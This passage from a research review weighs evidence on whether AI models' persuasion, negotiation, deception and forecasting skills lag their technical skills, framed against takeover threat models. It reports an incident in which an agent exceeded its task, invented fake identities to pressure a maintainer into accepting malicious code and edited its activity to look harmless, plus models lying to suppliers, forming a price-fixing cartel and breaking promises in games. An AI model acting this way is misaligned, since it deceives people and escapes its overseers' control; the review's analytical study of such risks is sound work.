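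None of the tests covered negotiation, deception or theory of mind. Planning comes closest to strategy, but the planning problems had no opponent.

Results from other studies of technical subjects are mixed. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training made models better at puzzles but often worse at coding, whereas Huan and colleagues' model gained 11 points in programming. Training on code also made one model's answers so rigid that, in other subjects, the scoring program had trouble finding them.

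*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covered six subjects. Training on other subjects readily improved models' performance in mathematics, code and science, which the researchers attribute to how often these three appear in pretraining. They concluded that reinforcement learning is more domain-specific than people had recognised. Selecting problems by difficulty helped within a subject but reduced transfer to others.

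*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also used six subjects, none of them social, because its method requires answers that a program can match or code that it can run. The shortage of automatic checks therefore limits research on transfer as well as training itself.

### From checkable questions to open-ended ones

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes closer to the fourth premise by including open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots. The researchers varied the questions models practised on and the scoring method. Some models received scores from an automatic check and others from a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer.

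Training models on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved their mathematics and code nearly as much as training them on mathematics with automatic checks. But with automatic checks, improvement on open-ended requests levelled off whichever questions the models were trained on, and further gains required a reward model.

This study supports the fourth premise better than the other training studies do, because it found transfer from unverifiable work to verifiable work but only limited transfer the other way. But the models had just 3 to 8 billion weights, and AI judges graded the open-ended answers. Writing a reply that a judge likes is also very different from outmanoeuvring a rival.

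### From games to mathematics and negotiation

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on games improves mathematics. They used self-play to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had only been pretrained, on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Its average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the self-play included none of the problems. Models with more previous training gained much less. An instruction-trained Llama model improved by 2 points, and a DeepSeek model that was already good at mathematical reasoning improved by 1.4 points.

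Liu and colleagues also trained specialists on one game each. The tic-tac-toe specialist helps test the fourth premise, because a program can check tic-tac-toe perfectly and the game requires no persuasion. The table shows the percentage of games each player won against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash. The last column shows results for an ordinary instruction-trained model without this game training.

| Game | Random moves | Before training | Tic-tac-toe specialist | Negotiation specialist | Ordinary model |
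|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 24.5 | 17.5 | 56.6 | 27.7 | 52.7 |
| Simple poker | 31.3 | 21.5 | 24.4 | 16.8 | 48.5 |
| Negotiation | 8.2 | 15.6 | 30.5 | 39.1 | 46.2 |
| Truth and Deception | not tested | 49.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | 75.5 |

Practising tic-tac-toe nearly doubled the model's win rate in negotiation and raised it by 30 points in Truth and Deception. This is weak evidence that the game taught social skill, because before training the model played tic-tac-toe and poker worse than a player choosing moves at random. It probably lost many games by making invalid moves, and practice at almost any game could correct that. The ordinary model, without any of this training, did nearly as well as the trained one in Truth and Deception and better in negotiation.

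Direct practice mattered more when the specialists played one another. The negotiation specialist won 62.7% of its negotiations, compared with 30.4% for the tic-tac-toe specialist. In Truth and Deception, which neither had practised, their win rates were closer, at 55.8% and 48.7%. Tic-tac-toe may have taught the model how to take part in a game, but practising negotiation produced a better negotiator. This fits the large gains Hua and colleagues got from direct training.

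### Deception in *Among Us*

In the game Among Us, two impostors try to kill the other players without being identified, while five crewmates complete tasks and vote to remove suspects. For their paper *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 games between 18 released models. They gave the models the rules but no advice on how to deceive. They rated each model's results as an impostor and as a crewmate separately.

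Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much better impostors than the other models but no better as crewmates. If training on mathematics and code caused this, it made the models better at deceiving but not at detecting deception. That would weaken human control, because people may rely on AI models to notice when other models are lying.

The experiment can't show that the training was responsible, because the models also differed in size, age and developer. In a separate set of 400 games, Llama-3.3-70B did better as an impostor and the much smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. Neither is a reasoning model, so size alone might produce the same pattern.

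An impostor's results depend on choosing whom to kill, and doing it where nobody will see, as well as on deception. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games and found that AI impostors usually gave evasive answers rather than outright lies. They became more evasive under social pressure, but this rarely helped them win. The reasoning models may therefore have won partly by planning their moves better, which would be a more technical kind of transfer.

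### Thinking longer about other people

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary models on three theory-of-mind tests. ToMBench covers a broad range of beliefs, desires and emotions, ToMATO uses conversations between characters, and HiToM includes beliefs nested up to four layers deep. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's accuracy first and the reasoning model's second, in percent. In the two Qwen columns, both figures come from the same weights, first with thinking off and then with it on.

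| Test | DeepSeek V3 / R1 | Qwen3-8B off / on | Qwen3-32B off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench | 76.3 / 80.1 | 67.4 / 72.9 | 75.4 / 77.5 |
| ToMATO | 78.2 / 74.9 | 70.5 / 64.8 | 73.2 / 71.4 |
| HiToM | 69.4 / 54.9 | 55.8 / 48.1 | 58.6 / 68.0 |

Reasoning helped on ToMBench, hurt on ToMATO and had mixed effects on HiToM. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. Gong and colleagues concluded that prolonged thinking damages social reasoning and that progress in mathematics and code does not fully transfer.

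The experiment has a flaw that could explain some of the damage. Where they could, Gong and colleagues limited each output to 2,048 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so the model may often have run out of space before answering. Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% when it was made to stop thinking after 1,500 tokens and answer, which was higher than its score with thinking simply turned on or off. The extra thinking may have been harmful, or the model may just have needed room to finish.

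*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) reported that several reasoning models did worse on theory-of-mind tasks than ordinary models prompted to reason step by step. Its researchers inferred that training on mathematics and programming does not generalise to social reasoning, but they relied on comparisons between released models.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, obtained more favourable results. They used established psychological tests, along with new stories containing the kinds of small change that had made GPT-3 fail. Reasoning models coped with these changes more consistently than ordinary ones. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to greater reliability at finding the right answer, not to a new ability to understand minds, and they warn that their comparisons were not perfectly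 controlled.

Thinking can also change how a model interprets a remark. If a party leader says that some of her members will vote for a bill, most listeners infer that not all of them will. Taken literally, though, "some" doesn't exclude "all". Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested such inferences in 40 open models with thinking turned up and down. Thinking made 30 of them interpret "some", "or" or both more literally. The everyday reading of "some" became 28 points less common in Qwen3-8B and 21 points less in GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4 moved in the opposite direction.

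The same kind of thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score by 17.5 points on one test of understanding indirect answers and by 10.7 points on figurative language. An AI political adviser that thought for longer might therefore be better at recognising a polite refusal but worse at working out how many votes the party leader had really promised.

### Why skill might transfer

One explanation for transfer is that training teaches general habits, such as planning, checking and going back after a mistake. Liu and colleagues used a separate model to classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, their model worked through possible cases one at a time in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, so some habits transferred much more than others. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement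 learning on mathematics mainly changed the model's use of logical words such as "But" and "So", which also fits a change in general habits.

The habit of considering cases one by one, learned from mathematics and code, could help a model with strategy. The model might list the ways each wavering member of a group could react if a proposal's sponsors refuse a concession. But it can do this without being able to predict which reaction will happen.

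Training also makes models think for longer, which lets them consider more possibilities but doesn't reliably improve the answer. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* links longer answers to better results only in some subjects. In Kou and colleagues' experiment, thinking for 128 tokens made Qwen3-8B 37 points more likely to read "some" in the everyday way than it was with no thinking, but thinking for 1,024 tokens made it 22 points less likely.

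A third possibility is that the model already has the skill from pretraining and reinforcement learning only draws it out. De Haan and colleagues cite research in which models trained with RLVR became more efficient at solving problems that the original model could already solve. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base quickly got better at mathematics whether it trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. The model is unlikely to have learned much mathematics from logic puzzles, so much of the ability was probably there already. But Liu and colleagues found that playing against random opponents didn't improve their model's reasoning, so not every kind of practice draws the skill out.

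If training on mathematics and code mainly draws out skills a model already has, it could improve the model's political skill quickly, but only up to a limit. A little training on code might make the model more reliable at using what it learned from memoirs and debates, but further training on code would add little beyond what it learned in pretraining. Better pretraining could then raise the limit, even if nobody trained the model specifically on politics.

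### Greenblatt and Reed on transfer

Ryan Greenblatt expects broad but uneven transfer. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that "we still see transfer to everything", with AI by far the best in some fields and quite a bit worse in others. He finds it difficult to name a field with hard-to-verify results in which models didn't improve a lot between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. He also suspects that Mythos's training tasks differ greatly from the tasks people use it for, and that much of its usefulness therefore depends on transfer.

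The improvement in AI's strategic and social skills since GPT-4 is weak evidence about whether training on mathematics and code carries over to them, because pretraining, human feedback and direct training in those skills also changed over the same period. It is better evidence about when AI will acquire the skills needed for a takeover, because a model that became a skilled negotiator through better pretraining would be just as capable as one that learned from code.

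Reed quotes Zhengdong Wang's observation that each increase in scale used to bring "bundles of capabilities", whereas developers now have to unlock them one at a time. He says the results are uneven, and that an AI can, for example, outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still consistently lose at tic-tac-toe. He admits he may be misjudging how well reinforcement learning generalises, but argues that if broad transfer existed, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now.

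Huan and colleagues' experiment counts against the strongest version of Reed's view, because training on mathematics alone improved performance in programming and science. *Where and What to Reward?* supports his view on open-ended work. Companies' spending on separate training environments, which Reed takes as a sign of poor transfer, is also compatible with Greenblatt's view. If transfer makes a model mediocre at negotiation and direct practice makes it good, a company that wants a good negotiator will pay for the practice.

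These training experiments may not settle the disagreement, because they used small models, with at most 32 billion weights, and a model's behaviour can change with size. Kou and colleagues also tested words such as "good", which listeners often take to mean "not excellent". Thinking made this reading less common in Qwen3-4B but more common in Qwen3-8B.

A more decisive experiment would start with a capable model that already follows instructions and rules. Researchers would train it further on mathematics and code alone, then test whether it had become better at negotiating with unfamiliar opponents. A small version would need little computing, since each training run for *Where and What to Reward?* took the equivalent of 20 to 27 hours on a single graphics processor. However, even a clear improvement would apply only to short negotiations.

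## How well current systems persuade, negotiate and deceive

Tests of released models can show how good the models are at a skill now, but not which part of training produced it. Researchers have compared AI with skilled people in persuasion and, less often, in negotiation. Most of the evidence on deception and alliances comes from games in which AI models play only each other, so we can infer little from it about how they would do against people.

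### Persuading strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI model, without being told which. They then rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

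The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved people's views and how much further AI moved them.

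| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. It may have helped a little, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No individual reliably beat the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on which group that person belonged to.

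AI's lead in persuasion seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

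These results are strong evidence against a lag in persuasion by text. They are much weaker evidence that AI understands people better than a human debater does, because the AI's lead disappeared when both worked at the same speed. An AI system attempting a takeover would have no reason to slow down, but its speed would not help everywhere. People cannot absorb 37 claims in a brief conversation, and the experiments did not test speech or face-to-face meetings.

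The fourth experiment measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of about 15 pence is more certain.

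### From a conversation to lasting influence

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the donors received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

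How much this fading matters depends on what the persuader needs. If a bill is one vote short, talking to a legislator the night before the vote could be enough to pass it, even if she regrets her vote a month later. Keeping her in a coalition for a year would take repeated persuasion, and the experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. She would also hear from the bill's opponents, but nobody argued the other side in the experiments' conversations.

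A political leader also needs people to take risks and make sacrifices based on a promise. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is a very small sacrifice. The participants also didn't know whoever was persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI might not be more persuasive than someone the listener already knows and trusts, and that experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople might do better than the people they tested.

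### Negotiating with people

Researchers often score a negotiation by comparing the deal with what each side would get by walking away. Suppose a seller has another offer of $400,000 for a building, and the buyer could get a similar building elsewhere for $500,000. Any price in between benefits both, so they have $100,000 of gain to divide. At $440,000, the buyer gets 60% of the gain and the seller gets 40%.

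*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to score negotiations between GPT-5 and business students at an elite American university who had just taken a negotiation course. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 was always the buyer and took 60.3% of the gain on average. In 40 negotiations over a job offer with several terms, the students took 53.8%, but their lead over GPT-5 could easily be chance. The students had received coaching for that kind of negotiation immediately beforehand, while GPT-5 had extra prompts that helped it track the other side's preferences and plan its next move.

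GPT-5 was therefore about as good as trained students, and better at haggling over a single price. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which trained students negotiated about as well as professionals. But the students in this study were negotiating for course credit and entry in a lottery, not for their livelihoods, and each negotiation lasted at most six rounds.

When a deal has several terms, good negotiators also increase the joint gain by trading terms they care less about for terms they care more about. Zhu and colleagues tested this in another job offer negotiation, pairing students with students and each model with a copy of itself. The table shows how much of the largest possible joint gain each pair achieved, with and without the extra prompts.

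| Pair | Share of possible gain | With planning prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Business students | 87.4% | not tested |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did significantly worse than the students only when it wasn't given the prompts. Poor results in a social task can reflect how someone set up the model, so such a gap would offer little protection, since anyone can write better prompts.

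Zhu and colleagues also used AI judges, checked against human ratings, to look for lies. When models negotiated with each other, the judges found a lie rate of about 11% for Grok 4 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Models tended to get a larger share when they lied more than their opponent, and a smaller share when they seemed more trustworthy. Both effects were modest, at about two percentage points of the share for a typical difference between opponents. A liar risks little in a negotiation with no future dealings, so a model could score well here through habits that would ruin an alliance.

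### Agents that trade for people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded on their behalf for a week without consulting them. The models made 186 deals for real goods, worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees later met to exchange the goods, and one received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

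Anthropic secretly ran parallel versions of the market in which Claude Opus 4.5 represented some employees and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 represented others. Nobody carried out these deals. The two models traded many of the same items, and on average Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought one for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

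The employees didn't seem to notice that Opus bargained better. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. If people can't tell when an AI agent is out-bargaining them, an AI system could gain resources without provoking resistance. But people may examine a government contract more closely than a deal over a few dollars between colleagues. The experiment also included no human negotiators, so it shows that a more capable model bargains better than a weaker one but doesn't show whether either bargains better than a person.

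### Whether people accept an AI as a partner

An AI system may also get worse terms because people know it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played a bargaining game in groups of three. At least two players had to agree on how to divide 12 points, and they could leave the third with nothing. The screen described some players as AI, although all were human.

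In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less. Other players left them out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the loss came from worse terms in the agreements they joined. When a player labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, the average opening offer gave 3.3 points to the opponent labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. The penalty hardly changed over ten rounds with the same partners. It was also similar when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, though the study could not rule out a modest difference.

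Better bargaining skill might not remove this barrier to coalition-building. The barrier may matter less for one-to-one persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People may accept an argument from a machine and still bargain harder with it than with a person. A system could also avoid the penalty by pretending to be a person. We can't infer from ten short rounds of an online game how people would treat an AI that had kept its promises to them for a year.

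Actual AI models may also bargain differently from the people who played them. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises a study in which groups of language models and groups of people made similar total gains. The models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. A cautious bargainer may be good at forming a coalition but get little from it.

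### Games of deception and alliance

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest tournament of this kind, with about 31,500 games of Werewolf played only by released models. In each game, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who eliminate others at night and try to avoid suspicion during the day. The rest discuss who the werewolves are and vote to remove suspects.

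Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did best overall, deceiving well as werewolves and reasoning and cooperating well as villagers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was weak as the Seer, a villager with secret knowledge of other players' roles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that it struggled to share what it knew without drawing suspicion.

The models' rankings changed greatly between games. Gemini 3 Pro also led at chess but lost at poker, which GPT-5.2 won. Claude Opus 4.5 was near the bottom at chess and fourth of ten at poker. If strategic skill varies this much between games with fixed rules, a single score for it is unlikely to predict how a model would do in politics.

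Another Werewolf study, *CaM-Wolf* (2026), found that werewolves won far more often than villagers, whichever model played them. Werewolves have an advantage because they know which players are werewolves. But the researchers attribute most of the gap to the models' weakness at judging incomplete information, so some of the werewolves' success may reflect gullible opponents rather than skill at deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found a similar imbalance between deceiving and detecting deception in Among Us.

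*SocialGym* (2026) studied leadership in games where players vote each other out. After a model called for a vote against a player, 65% of the other players' votes went to that player, compared with 24% expected by chance. GPT-5 mini was the most persuasive. After its first call against a player, 74% of the others' votes went to that player. But the same model came last in Game Arena's Werewolf games, where the other players were stronger. The SocialGym figures probably overstate how much the models led each other, since some may have voted against the named player because that player was already the obvious target.

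The board game Diplomacy is a better test of whether models keep an alliance together. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, an AI judge identified the promises each model made in eight games against other models, to see which ones it later broke. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. The rate had no clear relationship to model size. The researchers call this inconsistency, which is a useful caution because a model can break a promise through treachery or by forgetting it. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reported that the most successful models learned to lie and betray their allies.

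Betrayal can be good play in Diplomacy, a game of conquest, but a player who breaks a third to a half of its promises would soon run out of allies where people remember its past conduct. These games also used models from 2025, and all the players were AI. *CaM-Wolf* tested its Werewolf agent against human players, but that agent was trained specially for the game, so the test provides little evidence about released models in general.

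### Fake identities and a real maintainer

In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had tried to deceive real people without anyone telling them to. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents were working on a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

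In the most serious case, an agent powered by Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

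The agent combined several of the social skills listed as requirements for a takeover. It chose a person with authority over something it sought, invented supporters and changed its story under suspicion. Its goal was purely technical, so a model may turn to social methods when engineering alone fails to achieve its goal. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. This simple form of coordination is easier than building a coalition because the agents already had the same task.

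The case is less alarming as a measure of skill. The maintainer had good reason to be suspicious and could examine the code, whereas participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues had little at stake and rarely recognised false claims. An AI that easily persuades strangers may do much worse against someone whose job is to check. But AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

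The test conditions also make it hard to say how often this would happen elsewhere. AISI had switched off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its task, though agents also misbehaved in some runs without that fault. It isn't clear when the agent understood that its actions were real. The public account is based on AISI's own investigation, and Scientific American reported that AISI declined its interview requests. AISI plans an independent review by METR.

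### Level, rate and arrival

The evidence against a level lag is strongest for persuasion, where AI beat every group of experts that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. In two-party negotiation, the best models are about as good as trained students or better. Deception has no human benchmark of similar quality. In alliances, AI's high rate of broken promises is a sign of weakness, but it doesn't show how AI compares with people. The claim that AI's social competence lags as a whole is therefore too broad.

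It is harder to tell whether social skill is improving more slowly than technical skill. In *This House Debates AI*, an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Newer systems have a clear lead over elite debaters, but some of the apparent progress may come from a change of method. Independent raters decided who won the earlier debates, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in the listener's own views and set no limit on how much the AI wrote. They also used ChatGPT-4o, whose family dates from the same year as Llama 3.1.

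Zhu and colleagues tested calculation as well as bargaining, so their results allow a closer comparison. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the score for accurate calculation in their negotiations rose from 5.4% to 99.6%, while joint gains rose from 80.5% to 96%. That smaller rise still took the models from below the students to above them. GPT-5.2 then calculated perfectly but achieved slightly lower joint gains than GPT-5. These figures neither establish nor rule out that bargaining is improving more slowly than calculation, because a percentage point on one measure isn't equivalent to a percentage point on the other.

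Whether AI will gain the social skill for a takeover later than the technical skill depends on the plan. If an AI needed only to talk one careless employee into granting it access, present models might already be persuasive enough. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes a more demanding scenario, in which an AI combines communication and social engineering with long-range planning. The AI would have to keep people's cooperation for months while others tried to expose it. The longest follow-up in these studies measured the effects of a single conversation after ten months, and none of the studies tested whether an AI could hold a coalition of people together for even a few weeks.

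## How well current systems forecast, plan and run long projects

Researchers have tested the strategic competence of released AI systems by having them forecast world events, run simulated businesses for a year and play national leaders in a nuclear crisis. AI now predicts events a few months ahead about as well as very good human forecasters. Its results on the other tasks are harder to judge, mainly because few of the studies had people do the same work. Nobody has measured how well an AI system can hold a political alliance together.

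### Forecasting against people

In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, for the first time. Hundreds of entrants predicted things like the price of crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning system, which beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Strong forecasting systems are therefore cheap to build from language models that anyone can use.

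The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Metaculus also runs a stricter contest between AI systems, which it calls bots, and ten professionals with excellent records. As Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains, the professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another, while the bots can't see their forecasts. Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

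100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually happened. If the professionals gave it 80% and the bots 70%, the bots score about −13. The table shows their average scores, including the latest from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts each average into the probability that the bots would typically have given an outcome when the professionals gave it 50%.

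| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The gaps in both 2026 contests are small enough to be due to chance. Individual professionals still have an edge over individual bots, though it is shrinking. Nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

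ForecastBench, another contest, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Some questions come from data series such as share prices, which suit systems that can process a lot of data. Others come from prediction markets and more often require judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed out that in April the superforecasters still led the best AI on market questions, by 80.3 to 75.8. By July a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on these questions too.

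This comparison is weaker than Metaculus's because the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although discussion normally improves their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the institute also acknowledges the problem with the old baseline.

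Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they are shown. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no entrant with enough results to test reliably beat the market price, and neither did the superforecasters. An entrant could therefore score about as well as the best on these questions by repeating the price, and the finding doesn't show that people have better judgment.

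### What a forecast leaves out

Strategists need to know what would happen if they acted differently, but forecasting tournaments rarely include such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional ones, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on them. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the top superforecasters.

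Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a strategist. Suppose a bill's sponsors offer concessions to ten reluctant members, and four vote for it. They offer nothing to ten friendly members, and nine vote for it. A forecaster who learns that a member received an offer should lower the estimated chance of a yes vote from 65% to 40%. That forecast is correct, but a strategist who thought the offer caused the drop would stop making concessions. Without concessions, perhaps only one of the reluctant members would have voted yes.

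To measure whether AI can tell the difference, researchers need to replay history with one decision changed. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilization, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one move and see what happens. An AI that can tell the difference in a game might not be able to do so in politics.

In a tournament, the organisers also decide which questions are worth asking, whereas an adviser to the bill's sponsors would first have to think of a concession that nobody had proposed. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge in forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

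### Running a business

Running a business requires decisions as well as predictions, and a bad order can lose money for months. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested models on running a simulated vending machine. Each task was very simple, but the models' performance often deteriorated over a long run. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, reliable ones may go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

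The table shows the average final balance for some of each company's models, roughly from older to newer. It includes three models that Andon Labs added in late September in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Developer | Older | | | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: $8,018 | Opus 4.7: $10,937 | Opus 5: $11,182 | Opus 5.5: $9,235 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: $7,524 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619 | GPT-6 Astra: $15,515 | GPT-6 Sol: $14,428 |
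| xAI | Grok 4.3: $35 | Grok 4.5: $3,887 | Grok 4.6: $9,047 | Grok 4.7: $10,537 |

The best models work at a steady rate all year, so they have largely stopped losing track of the business. Andon Labs attributes the rest of their success to getting good prices, by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers.

Several models also lied to get those prices. Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 for a soda but told another that it paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers too. But GPT-6 Astra made the most money and, according to Andon Labs, never lied, so a high score doesn't require deception.

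In a competitive version, where several models run machines at the same location, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price-fixing cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. These results suggest that a model's inclinations, as well as its skill, affect whether it forms a simple alliance such as a cartel.

Language models also play the suppliers, and they may be easier to fool than real wholesalers. Real customers can be harder to handle too. In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its office. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into discounts. Andon Labs, which operates real vending machines, says that experience inspired the cheating suppliers and late deliveries in its newer test. These additions make the simulation more realistic, but a high score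 still doesn't show that a model would make a profit in an office.

In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents acted as the farmers, roasters and retailers in a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days, bargaining and trading with one another as each tried to maximise its own income. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. The simulation is a closer test of strategic competence than running a single machine, because each firm's profit depends on partners and rivals who are also planning. But all the firms were run by AI, so the result only shows how the models rank against one another.

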